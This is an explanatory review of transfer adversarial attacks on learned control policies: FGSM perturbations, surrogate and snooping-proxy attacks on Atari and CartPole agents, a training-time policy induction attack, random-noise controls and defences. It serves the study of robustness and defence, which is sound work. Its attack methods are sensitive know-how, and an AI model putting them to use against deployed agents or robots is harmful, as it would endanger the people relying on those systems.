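# Transfer attacks between learned control policies

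## How an attack made on one policy can fool another

A policy is a function, in most current systems a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. It might map the last few frames of an Atari game to a joystick move, or a robot's camera images to motor commands. An adversarial perturbation is a change to such an input, usually limited in size, that an attacker chooses to make the policy act badly. In a transfer attack, the attacker works out the perturbation on one policy, the surrogate, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) they can inspect. They then use it on another policy, the target, whose weights they cannot inspect. If such attacks work, keeping a policy's weights secret protects it less than an operator might hope.

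### How a policy learns

Most policies in the attack literature are trained by reinforcement learning or behaviour cloning. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) describes reinforcement learning as a cycle in which the agent observes the current state, acts, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. The return is the total reward over one episode, such as one game, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the expected return.

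Behaviour cloning needs no reward. An expert, often a person steering the robot, records demonstrations, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the expert's observation, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label from a picture. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) describes treating imitation as supervised prediction as the dominant way to imitate an expert from recordings alone. The data are fixed before training starts, whereas the observations a reinforcement learner trains on depend on the actions it has taken, and therefore on its own earlier weights.

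### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a cheap way to compute a perturbation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It is easiest to follow on a policy with no hidden layers. Suppose the policy chooses between left and right by computing one score,

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where x holds the n input values (pixel brightnesses, say) and w the weights. It goes right when the score is positive. Call the score's distance from zero the margin of the preferred action.

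The attacker may add a perturbation η to the input but may not change any single value by more than ε, the perturbation budget. The perturbation changes the score by w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ. Each term involves only one input, so the attacker can minimize each term separately by subtracting ε from every input with a positive weight and adding ε to every input with a negative weight. This gives η = −ε·sign(w) and lowers the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), the largest drop possible within the budget. Against a policy that prefers left, the attacker adds ε·sign(w) instead.

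The total change in a linear model's score can grow with the number of inputs, even if the limit on the change to each input stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues note that if the average weight has size m, changing each of n inputs by up to ε can move the score by εmn. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tests attacks on Atari policies that take in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values. In a linear policy of that size, changing every pixel by a thousandth of the brightness range could move the score by about 28m. A single pixel of average weight would have to change by 28 times its full range to have the same effect.

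A real network has no single weight vector. It does have a loss J(θ, x, y), which measures how far the output for input x, under weights θ, lies from a desired output y. The gradient of J with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM treats the network as if it were linear around x and lets this gradient play the part of w:

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

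For the linear policy above, this formula gives the earlier answer. Unlike a classifier, a policy has no correct label to use as y, so Huang and colleagues assume that the policy performs well and treat its preferred action as correct. One of the learning algorithms they use, the deep Q-network (DQN), needs a further step. A DQN estimates the future reward of each action and always takes the action with the highest estimate, so a tiny change in the input almost never changes its output, and the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore turn the estimates into smooth probabilities, but only for the attacker's calculation.

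The approximation is crude, but it works. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and made a small linear classifier misread 99.9% of the images and a deeper network 89.4%. They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts some doubt on that explanation. It reports that the path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, packed more densely than along random directions. So the linear policy is a good guide to the mechanism, but we should not expect its exact numbers to hold for a deep network.

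### One perturbation, two sets of weights

The attacker now has the surrogate's weights, (2, −1, 1, −2), instead of the target's, (1, −2, 2, 1). Both policies prefer to go right, and ε is 0.1.

| Input | Surrogate's weight | Target's weight | Change made for the target | Effect on the target | Change made for the surrogate | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
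| 2 | −1 | −2 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | | | | −0.6 | | −0.4 |

An attack made on the target lowers its margin by 0.6. The transferred attack lowers it by only 0.4, because the fourth weight has opposite signs in the two policies, so that part of the perturbation raises the target's margin slightly. If the attacker picks signs at random, the average effect is 0. When the target's margin is 0.3, both attacks change its action. When the margin is 0.5, only the attack made on the target succeeds, though a transferred attack with a budget of 0.15 would also succeed. Transfer between the same two policies can therefore depend on the observation.

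The surrogate's weights need not closely match the target's. The attack uses only their signs, and the perturbation helps the attacker as long as those signs agree with the target's on more than half of the target's total absolute weight. Goodfellow and colleagues state the general condition that the perturbation's direction must have a positive dot product with the gradient of the target's loss, and ε must be large enough.

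With many inputs, the surrogate's signs need to match the target's only slightly more often than chance for a transferred attack to have much more effect than random noise. Suppose a linear target has 28,224 weights of equal size and the surrogate's signs match 55% of them. The transferred attack keeps a tenth of the full effect. Noise with random signs mostly cancels out, so its typical effect is the full effect divided by the square root of 28,224, or 1/168 of it. The transferred attack would therefore have about 17 times the effect of typical noise. Whether it changes the action still depends on the margin.

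### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and computes the gradient directly. Few real attackers have this access, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst adversary.

In grey-box transfer, the attacker knows the target policy's learning algorithm and network architecture but not its weights. The attacker trains a policy of the same kind from a different random starting point and computes the attack on that policy. In black-box transfer, the attacker does not know the learning algorithm either and has to use some other kind of surrogate.

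A query attack needs no surrogate. The attacker sends inputs to the target, reads the outputs, and searches for a perturbation that works. The outputs may include confidence scores, from which the attacker can estimate a gradient, or only the final decision, which makes the search harder. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against classifiers. Attackers can also combine the two approaches by using the target's answers as labels to train a surrogate.

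Authors use "black-box" differently, which matters when comparing results. Huang and colleagues apply it to both of their transfer settings, including one in which the attacker knows the algorithm, hyperparameters and architecture and lacks only the random starting point. This report calls that setting grey-box transfer. Both of their attackers can also train in the target's own simulator, which an outsider attacking a warehouse robot might well not have. NIST uses "black-box" for an attacker who knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. An attacker relying on transfer alone does not need query access.

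### Transfer between image classifiers

Researchers first observed this phenomenon in image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves. They trained two small networks with different layer sizes on one half and a third network on the other. Then they distorted test images just enough for the first network to misclassify all of them. The second network misclassified 26.2% of these images, and the third, trained on the other half, misclassified 5.9%. When the team increased the root-mean-square change per pixel from about 0.06 to 0.1, these error rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of the larger size produced error rates of 2.8% and 2.7%.

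The jump from 5.9% to 43% fits the linear example. A distortion loses some of its effect when transferred from the surrogate to the target, and one just strong enough to fool the surrogate has no margin to make up for that loss.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured how often perturbations made for one model changed a second model's output. Between neural networks each trained on a separate set of 10,000 images, at least 49% of the attacks transferred. The rates varied far more between different kinds of model. Decision trees, which classify by a chain of yes-or-no tests, misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the altered images, depending on which model the attacker had used. A neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%.

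Attacks can transfer better in one direction than in the other. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on ordinary images and another on a mix of ordinary images and FGSM adversarial examples. Attacks made on the first network fooled the second 19.6% of the time, while attacks made on the second fooled the first 40.9% of the time.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that such an attack can work on a system run by somebody else. They trained a surrogate using only the labels they got by querying a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. The hosted classifier misclassified 84.24% of the images they then altered. They also found that the gradients of surrogates correlate with those of their targets, which must be true if the linear account is correct.

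Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the gradients line up because networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, which is stable because learning generalises from one sample of the data to another. On attacked MNIST images that both a deep network and a linear classifier misclassified, the two agreed on the wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a deliberately non-linear model, the agreement was 54.3%. They claim only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of transfer.

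This argument assumes that the models' training data come from a common source, which is not generally true of policies trained by reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues point out that the learning algorithm and even the random initial weights affect which states a reinforcement learner encounters. Two agents that play the same game equally well might have practised on different situations and might rely on different features of the screen. The surrogate's gradient might then be a poor guide to the target's. Cloned policies are closer to the classifier case, since two of them may have learnt from the same recordings. Even so, in an early experiment by Behzadan and Munir, described by Ilahi and colleagues, attacks transferred from one DQN to another with a success rate of 70%. Huang and colleagues then found transfer between separately trained Atari agents, including agents trained by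 different algorithms.

### Three measures of damage

Studies of attacks on policies report three quantities. The share of actions changed, a measure adapted from work on classifiers, is how often perturbing an observation changes the policy's action. Loss of return is the drop in total reward per episode under attack; Huang and colleagues average it over ten episodes. Loss of task success, common in robotics, is the drop in the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task.

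The share of actions an attack changes does not determine how much it lowers the success rate, because a policy runs in closed loop, so each action changes what the policy observes next. Suppose an attack spoils 5% of a robot's steps at random, the task takes 50 steps, and any spoiled step makes the task fail, as it might for a robot carrying a full glass. The chance of completing the task is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the robot can instead correct a bad movement at the next step, spoiling the same 5% of steps may hardly reduce its success rate.

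The theory of imitation learning contains the same contrast. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a cloned policy that errs with probability p on the observations an expert would meet. Over T steps, the policy can make as many as T²p mistakes, because one mistake may lead to observations unlike any in the demonstrations, where it makes more mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) likewise attributes the T² factor to the learner's inability to recover from a mistake.

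Ross and colleagues also give a milder bound, for a policy that errs at rate p on the observations it meets itself. Such a policy does worse than the expert by at most uTp, where u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is; if not, u can grow in proportion to T. With p at 5% and T at 50 steps, a policy that recovers at once loses 2.5 steps on average. If the first error instead ruins every later step, the average loss is about 32 steps.

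These figures assume that errors fall at random, but an attacker can choose when to cause them. Ilahi and colleagues describe an attack by Lin and colleagues that perturbed only 25% of Atari agents' inputs and did as much harm as earlier attacks on every input. A later method by Sun and colleagues needed to attack only one step in a car-racing simulator and two in the games Pong and Breakout. Such an attack would look negligible if measured by the share of actions it changed.

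Return and success also measure different things. A robot that carries a cup across the table but drops it at the last moment has failed, though it may have collected most of its reward. A robot that completes the task slowly may lose reward and still succeed. The drop in success rate that an attack can cause is limited by the policy's success rate without an attack, so a policy that normally succeeds in 30% of attempts can lose at most 30 percentage points.

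### Why an attack needs a random control

A policy may fail under a transferred perturbation for reasons unrelated to the surrogate. It may already be unreliable, or any perturbation of that size may make it fail. To account for these possibilities, experimenters also apply a random perturbation of the same size as a control and compare how much each one reduces performance.

In the linear example, random signs do not change the target's margin on average, but 3 of the 16 possible sign patterns lower it by 0.4 or more. Random signs would therefore change the action almost one time in five on observations with a margin of 0.3. Szegedy and colleagues report a real case in which a heavily regularised classifier misread 22.7% of the images altered to fool a similar one. Almost none of that was transfer, because the classifier also misread 21.2% of its unaltered training images, and 22.7% of images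 with random noise about five times as large as the attack.

Control conditions matter more for robots, where the perturbation is often an adversarial patch, a visible square of optimised colours in the scene. A patch can cover the handle the robot needs to find, but so can a square of random colours in the same place. Suppose success falls from 90% to 50% under a transferred patch and to 55% under a random one. The optimisation then accounts for 5 of the 40 points lost. For a fair comparison, the random patch has to match the transferred one in size and position and be present at the same steps, since in closed loop a disturbance at a critical moment can do damage out of proportion to its size.

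Passing the random control is weak evidence that a policy can resist a real attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network without this training. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

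## Atari agents attacked through separately trained networks

Two teams tested transfer between game-playing agents in early 2017. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, attacked a DQN that played Pong. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), a survey of security problems in reinforcement learning, credits them with the first report that adversarial perturbations can mislead a trained agent. Huang and colleagues then ran the first systematic test, covering four games, three learning algorithms and two levels of attacker knowledge.

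### Four games and three learning algorithms

Huang and colleagues used three algorithms to train policies for each of four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. A DQN learns its reward estimates, called Q-values, from random samples of its stored past play. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) learns the probability of each action from complete episodes played by the current policy, and limits how much one update can change those probabilities. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) learns from many copies of the game in parallel and trains two outputs together, one for action probabilities and one for expected reward.

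All the policies had the same architecture, two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 256 units. The surrogate therefore always matched the target in structure, even when the two were trained with different algorithms.

Because training does not always produce a good player, the team trained five policies from different random weights for each game and algorithm, then kept up to three that scored within 80% of the maximum. Some combinations, such as Seaquest with A3C, left only one policy, so there was no second policy for the same game and algorithm to act as surrogate. Three policies give six surrogate-target pairs within one algorithm, and up to 18 pairs in which the surrogate was trained with a different algorithm. Averaging each return over ten episodes is enough to detect large drops, but with at most three policies per combination, it is hard to tell how much transfer varies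 between training runs.

### The damage with full access to the target

TRPO and A3C policies output action probabilities, so Huang and colleagues compute FGSM from the loss −log p(a*), where a* is the policy's preferred action. For a DQN, they first turn the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

p(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(b)), where the sum runs over all actions b.

Suppose a DQN has two actions with Q-values of 2.0 and 1.5. A perturbation that lowers the first to 1.9 doesn't change the chosen action. But it lowers the softmax probability of that action from 0.62 to 0.60 and raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.51, so the attacker can tell which direction to perturb the input.

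The team also varied what the perturbation budget limits. The standard version of FGSM limits the change to each pixel (the ℓ∞ norm). The other two versions limit the square root of the sum of squared changes (ℓ2) or the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1). All three budgets scale with the same ε, which makes them comparable. For these policies' 28,224 input values, ε = 0.001 gives the following limits.

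| Norm | Budget at ε = 0.001 | How the attacker spends it |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.001 for each value | Moves every value up or down by 0.001 |
| ℓ2 | 0.168 in total, as a root of summed squares | Changes each value in proportion to its gradient |
| ℓ1 | 28.2 in total, as a sum | Pushes the values with the largest gradients to black or white until the budget runs out |

An ℓ1 attacker with this budget can turn about 28 input values from black to white and leaves nearly all the others alone.

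In the white-box attacks, an ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.001 often cut the return by half or more. An 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so rounding removes a change this small. Huang and colleagues give this as proof that the perturbation is invisible. It also means that an attacker could not deliver the perturbation through an ordinary 8-bit video feed and would have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software.

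At equal ε, ℓ1 attacks did the most damage. In one Pong example, the best ℓ1 perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

Huang and colleagues found that DQN policies were the most vulnerable, especially to ℓ∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Later comparisons only partly agree. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) also found DQN agents more vulnerable than A3C agents in most games, but Pong was the exception. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) reports that ordinary DQNs performed very poorly under perturbations of 1/255, while an ordinary A3C agent held up about as well as some DQNs trained to resist attack. It attributes this partly to a difference in architecture. Architecture cannot explain the gap Huang and colleagues found, since their policies all shared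 one, but chance might explain some of it because there were so few policies.

### Transfer across policies and across algorithms

In the transfer tests, the attacker computes a new FGSM perturbation on the surrogate for every observation. In what Huang and colleagues call transferability across policies, a form of grey-box transfer, the surrogate is another top-scoring policy trained with the same algorithm on the same game. In transferability across algorithms, the surrogate is a policy trained with a different algorithm. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* that this attacker still has the target's network structure and training environment.

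Attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less. White-box attacks lowered the return most, followed by transfer across policies and then transfer across algorithms. In most games, transfer across algorithms still lowered the return significantly, especially at larger ε. The linear account predicts this pattern.

Huang and colleagues plotted the transfer results as curves of return against ε and gave no values for them in a table or in the text. The curves are enough to rank the three settings, but the results don't include a transfer rate to compare with the percentages known for image classifiers.

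The ranking holds except with ℓ1 perturbations, where attacks transferred between algorithms did nearly as much damage as white-box attacks in most combinations of game and algorithm.

A likely reason is that an ℓ1 attack changes only the pixels with the largest gradients, and these are probably similar for any two competent Pong policies, because both have to track the ball. An ℓ∞ attack also changes thousands of background pixels, where the surrogate's gradient may be mostly a product of chance in its training. Suppose two linear policies have the same 28 weights, each of size 100, for the pixels around the ball. Their other 28,196 weights have size 1, with signs that are unrelated between the two policies. At ε = 0.001, an ℓ∞ attack made on the target moves its score by 31, but a transferred one moves it by only about 2.8, because the effects of the small weights cancel out. An ℓ1 attack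 uses its whole budget on the 28 shared weights and moves the score by 2,800, whichever policy the attacker used. These two policies therefore reproduce both findings about ℓ1 attacks, that they do the most damage and lose the least in transfer.

Two more mundane explanations are also possible. If a white-box ℓ1 attack already drives the return to its minimum, a transferred attack can be much weaker and still produce the same curve. A fake ball might also mislead any program that plays Pong by looking for a ball, however it learnt to do so. Separating these possibilities would require comparing the attack with bright spots of the same number and size placed at random.

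If policies have weaknesses of their own as well as shared ones, it should be possible to make a perturbation that does not transfer. Tekgul and Asokan (2023) did this in *FLARE* to identify stolen policies. They searched for a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that can be added to any frame, that raised the loss of one Atari policy. The search penalised patterns that misled independently trained policies of the same architecture in the same way. In tests of six agents on two games, stolen copies chose the same actions as the original on every frame that carried the pattern, and the method did not wrongly identify any independent policy as a copy. Transfer between separately trained Atari agents therefore depends on the attacker's choice of perturbation as well as on how similar the agents are.

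### A second network trained on the same experience

The 70% transfer rate that Ilahi and colleagues quote comes from Behzadan and Munir, whose experiment was much narrower than the one by Huang and colleagues. They trained a DQN on a version of Pong written in Python, in which the paddle can move up, move down or stay still. At regular intervals they copied the network and drew 100 observations at random from its stored experience. For each observation, they used FGSM and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) to make perturbations intended to cause a randomly chosen wrong action. JSMA looks for the few pixels that most influence the output the attacker wants. JSMA perturbations always worked on the network they were computed for, while the success rate of FGSM slowly declined as training went on.

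They then trained a second Q-network with a similar architecture on the same stored experience and gave it the same perturbed observations. More than 70% of the perturbations from both methods also affected the second network.

This is an easy case for transfer because the two networks share the same experience, and the second gathered no data of its own. In a similar test, Szegedy and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on the same half of MNIST. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, each agent played its own games, so their results are more relevant to a real attacker, who would have to train a surrogate without the target's recordings.

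The 70% also measures changed actions on isolated frames, not lost return. While the ball is far away, a Pong player can make many wrong moves without losing a point. The agent was also a poor player, winning only 51% of the time after about 1.5 million iterations of regular training. A network that has not yet learnt to tell good moves from bad may change its action under a smaller perturbation than a strong player would.

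### A replica that learns alongside the target

The second network was preparation for what Behzadan and Munir call a policy induction attack, in which the attacker interferes with a DQN's training so that it learns the attacker's policy instead of a good one. A DQN in training uses two networks, a current one that it adjusts and an older copy that it refreshes at intervals. The older copy estimates the future reward from the next observation, and the DQN adjusts the current network towards that estimate. An attacker who can distort the estimate can therefore change what the agent learns.

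The attacker starts by training an agent whose reward is the opposite of the game score, so that it learns to lose. They also set up a replica of the target's DQN with random weights. Then, at every step of the target's training, the attacker does the following:

1. Record the target's observation, its action and its reward, and intercept the next observation before it arrives.
2. Look up which action the losing agent would take in that next observation.
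3. Use JSMA on the replica to find a perturbation that makes this action look best.
4. Train the replica on the perturbed observation, and pass the same observation to the target.

If the perturbation transfers, the target's older copy also gives the losing action the highest value, and the target learns from that value. In the experiment, the target's reward soon fell below that of an agent trained without interference, and the target kept losing for the rest of the run.

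The attacker does not need the target's weights but knows its reward function and roughly how often it updates the older copy of its network. The replica learns from the same altered observations as the target and at the same pace, so this is again transfer between networks with a common history. Behzadan and Munir compared the attacked agent only with an undisturbed one. A DQN trained on frames with random noise of the same size might also have played worse, but they did not measure by how much.

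A later experiment suggests that the common history helps. *Execute Order 66* (2022) describes a different training-time attack, which alters training data so that an agent learns to misbehave in one chosen situation. Initial attempts used alterations computed on a separate Breakout agent, and the target never showed the chosen misbehaviour. The paper suggests that this was because the two agents were at different stages of training and had probably started from different random weights. A replica that learns in step with its target avoids the difference in training stage.

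### Random noise as a control

Neither of the 2017 transfer studies compared its attack with random noise. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, did so for white-box attacks. They trained an A3C agent on Pong and added either an FGSM perturbation or random noise to every frame. Noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.02 hardly affected the agent, while noise between 0 and 0.05 severely reduced its score. FGSM worked with an ε of only 0.001. The weaker noise had a root-mean-square size about 12 times as large as the FGSM perturbation, so the damage from FGSM clearly came from its direction.

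They also computed a perturbation for one frame and kept it in place for the following nine. This did as much harm as computing a new perturbation for every frame, while perturbing only every tenth frame did little. A perturbation can evidently carry over from one observation to the next, at least for part of a game, which is a separate matter from whether it carries over to another policy.

This is not a control for the transfer curves. Transfer across algorithms worked best at larger values of ε, and as ε grows, the attack approaches the range where noise alone does damage. Zhao and colleagues found this overlap when they attacked DQN agents on Pong and Space Invaders through surrogates built from recordings of the target's play. The transferred perturbations lowered the score only marginally more than Gaussian noise of the same size. In Cartpole, a simple balancing task, they changed more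 actions than noise did but again reduced the reward by about the same amount.

In their experiments, defeating the Pong agent took a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.8, and affecting the Space Invaders agent took at least 4.0. Spread over one 84-by-84-pixel frame, those norms come to about 0.01 and 0.05 per pixel. The first is about ten times the white-box ε that often halved agents' returns in Huang and colleagues' experiments, and the second is close to the noise level that ruined the Pong agent's performance in Kos and Song's.

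Zhao and colleagues conclude that earlier work should also have used random noise as a baseline. They are right about the baseline, but they did not rerun the attack by Huang and colleagues, whose surrogates had learnt to play the game in the target's own environment. A surrogate trained only to predict another agent's moves may well have less useful gradients, so the 2017 transfer results could look better in a fair comparison with random noise.

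Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to such a test. They too found that small uniform noise significantly lowered the scores of ordinary Atari agents, and suggested that training on clean frames leaves agents unprepared for any disturbance. They therefore added random noise during training and attacked only agents trained this way. As a benchmark for their own attacks, they repeated Huang and colleagues' transfer across policies on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, using DQN and proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that, like TRPO, limits the size of each policy update. The transferred perturbations still reduced the agents' returns. Training with noise is not quite the same as measuring its effect at each budget, but it removes much of the reason to suspect that the agents would have failed under any disturbance.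 The results are therefore better evidence of transfer between Atari agents than the original curves, although they cover only surrogates trained with the target's own algorithm.

Inkawhich and colleagues also tried a stronger attack that refines the perturbation over many small steps. They were surprised to find its performance unimpressive compared with the one-step method's. They suggest that refinement fits the perturbation too closely to the surrogate, and that reinforcement learners may differ from one another more than classifiers do because each generates its own training data.

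### Agents trained to resist perturbations

Training on perturbed frames helps against white-box attacks. After Kos and Song retrained their Pong agent on random noise or FGSM perturbations, it resisted FGSM attacks, even at budgets much larger than the FGSM budget used in retraining. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, found that DQNs trained under FGSM attacks were more robust.

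Evidence about transfer to hardened agents is thinner. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, compared ordinary DQNs with versions that add random noise to their own weights during training. They ran white-box and transferred FGSM attacks with a budget of 1/255 on three Atari games. In all three, the noisy-weight agents' performance fell less under both kinds of attack. Behzadan and Munir attribute the improvement under transfer to the randomised weights, which would make the surrogate a less accurate approximation of the target. But the agents also did better under white-box attacks, which don't use a surrogate, so part of the improvement may come from general robustness.

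Stronger defences train the agent to keep its action stable under every perturbation up to a set size. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) attacked Atari agents trained by two such methods, SA-DQN and RADIAL, and found them much harder to attack than ordinary agents, even when the attacker had access to their weights. These agents played simpler versions of the games and saw one frame at a time instead of four, so their robustness may not extend to Huang and colleagues' setting.

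An attacker without the weights would normally do even worse against such agents, but may be able to get around the defence without a surrogate that resembles the target. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes 2023 work by Korkmaz in which agents trained with these two groups' methods remained vulnerable to perturbations along directions that do not depend on the particular policy.

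## Attackers who build a substitute by watching the target

Huang and colleagues let their attackers train surrogates in the same game as the target. Someone attacking a delivery robot probably won't have the simulator it learnt in, but may be able to watch it work. Inkawhich and colleagues tested how much damage such an attacker can do. Their example is a vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, where the policy chooses an action and sends it back on a separate channel. The attacker can read and alter the camera feed but can't practise in the environment. Whether they can also read the actions and rewards depends on which channels the operator has encrypted.

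### What the attacker overhears

Inkawhich and colleagues define four "snooping" threat models, which differ in the signals the attacker can read. The signals are states (S, here the game frames), actions (A) and rewards (R). The attacker trains a proxy from these signals, a network that learns a task related to the target's, and then uses it as the surrogate.

| Signals overheard | Proxy | What the proxy learns to predict |
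|---|---|---|
| States (S) | Psychic | The next frame |
| States and rewards (SR) | Assessor | The discounted sum of future rewards |
| States and actions (SA) | Imitator | The target's action |
| States, rewards and actions (SRA) | Any of the three | As above, with a rule for choosing when to attack |

An imitator is trained by behaviour cloning, with the target as the expert. The psychic is a more unusual surrogate because it predicts the next frame and its training data contains no actions. But the paddle's movement between two frames shows which way the agent moved it, so a network that predicts the next frame well must have learnt something about the agent's policy.

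The attacker then applies FGSM to the proxy, using the proxy's own output as the desired output y, as Huang and colleagues did with their surrogates. An assessor or psychic outputs numbers, and comparing its prediction with itself gives a loss of zero. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore add a small constant to y, and the perturbation pushes the predicted value or frame away from y.

The attack will transfer well if the proxy's gradient points the same way as the target's. Inkawhich and colleagues express this as choosing the proxy M that minimises

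(1/N) Σ ‖∇ₓJ_M(xᵢ) − c∇ₓJ_T(xᵢ)‖,

the average gap, over N inputs, between the gradients of the proxy's loss J_M and the target's loss J_T. The constant c allows the two gradients to differ in size, because the attack uses only their direction. An attacker can't train on this formula without the target's weights. They have to pick a task that seems likely to bring the gradients close together.

Training a proxy takes a lot of data. The attacker records 100,000 labeled observations, trains the proxy on them for 30 passes in batches of 64, and then repeats the process with new recordings until the proxy has had 2.5 million training iterations. If one iteration is one batch, that takes about 53 rounds of recording, or more than 5 million observations of the target playing.

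### How the proxies compare

The targets were the noise-trained agents for four Atari games described earlier. Inkawhich and colleagues perturbed every frame at five values of ε and compared the proxies with a surrogate trained in the target's own environment, which they call an upper bound. They did not run a white-box attack, so we can't tell how much more damage full access would have done. They plot the average return over ten episodes, with a line for an agent that picks its moves at random. The paper doesn't list the values, so we can rank the proxies but can't say exactly how much the return dropped.

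In all four games, imitators did about as much damage as the surrogate trained in the environment. Assessors generally needed a larger ε to match them. Psychics usually did less damage than imitators, but the two were roughly equal in Breakout. Inkawhich and colleagues think this is because the next frame in Breakout follows exactly from the current one, while other games contain things the agent doesn't control, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong. A psychic trained on Seaquest has to track every moving fish, including fish that hardly affect the agent's choice.

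If the imitator result holds up, keeping the simulator private adds little protection once an attacker can record what the target sees and does. Zhao and colleagues also built their surrogates from recordings, but the resulting attacks were barely more effective than random noise. The choice of targets may explain part of the difference, since noise alone does less harm to agents trained on noisy frames.

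An attacker who overhears all three signals can also choose when to attack. For each possible action, a version of the psychic predicts the next frame and the assessor estimates its value. The attacker turns these values into probabilities with a softmax and perturbs the frame only if the gap between the largest and smallest probabilities exceeds a threshold. If three moves have predicted values of 2, 0 and 0, the probabilities are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the gap is 0.68. If all three values are equal, the gap is zero and the attacker leaves the frame alone. This timing did markedly more damage than perturbing random frames with the same imitator, but less than timing based on a surrogate that had learnt which moves matter by playing the game.

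### Copies made from a few thousand recorded steps

*Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) used far fewer recordings on a far simpler task. In CartPole, the policy takes in four numbers describing a cart and the pole on top of it, and pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright for up to 500 steps. The attacker records 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 steps of the target's play. This attacker has some advantages over a snooping attacker because they see every reward and have a replica of the environment.

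The copying method is deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD). It first trains a Q-network on the recordings, with a loss that combines errors in predicting reward, a penalty on large weights and a term that favours the recorded action a*:

J_E = max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a*, a)] − Q(s, a*).

The margin l is 0 for the recorded action and 0.8 for any other. If the recorded action has a Q-value of 2.0 and the best alternative has 1.5, the loss is (1.5 + 0.8) − 2.0 = 0.3, even though the recorded action already has the higher Q-value. The loss reaches zero only when the recorded action leads by at least 0.8. After this phase, the copy continues training on its own play in the replica environment.

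Behzadan and Hsu copied targets trained with DQN, A2C (a version of A3C whose parallel workers update the network together) and PPO2 (an implementation of PPO). In each state, they looked for an FGSM perturbation with a step size of 0.01 that changed the copy's action. If they found one, they showed the target the same perturbed state. This table gives how many times per 500-step episode, on average, the target's action also changed.

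| Target's algorithm | 1,000 recorded steps | 2,500 recorded steps | 5,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.30 | 78.19 | 175.11 |
| A2C | 21.58 | 151.47 | 156.44 |
| PPO2 | 74.71 | 112.96 | 173.94 |

With 5,000 recorded steps, the attack changed about a third of the actions for all three algorithms. With 1,000, it changed 15% of PPO2's actions and less than 1% of DQN's. The low DQN figure is surprising because the copy is also a Q-network, which would seem to make it most similar to a DQN. However, Behzadan and Hsu appear to have made only one copy for each result, so an unlucky training run could explain the gap.

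They suggest that more recordings help because the copy's training data then look more like the target's. But they count a perturbation only if it fools the copy first and then the original. A copy made from fewer recordings might lower the count because fewer perturbations fool it, even if the same share of them transferred. They also didn't try random perturbations, which would change some actions when the two options were nearly tied.

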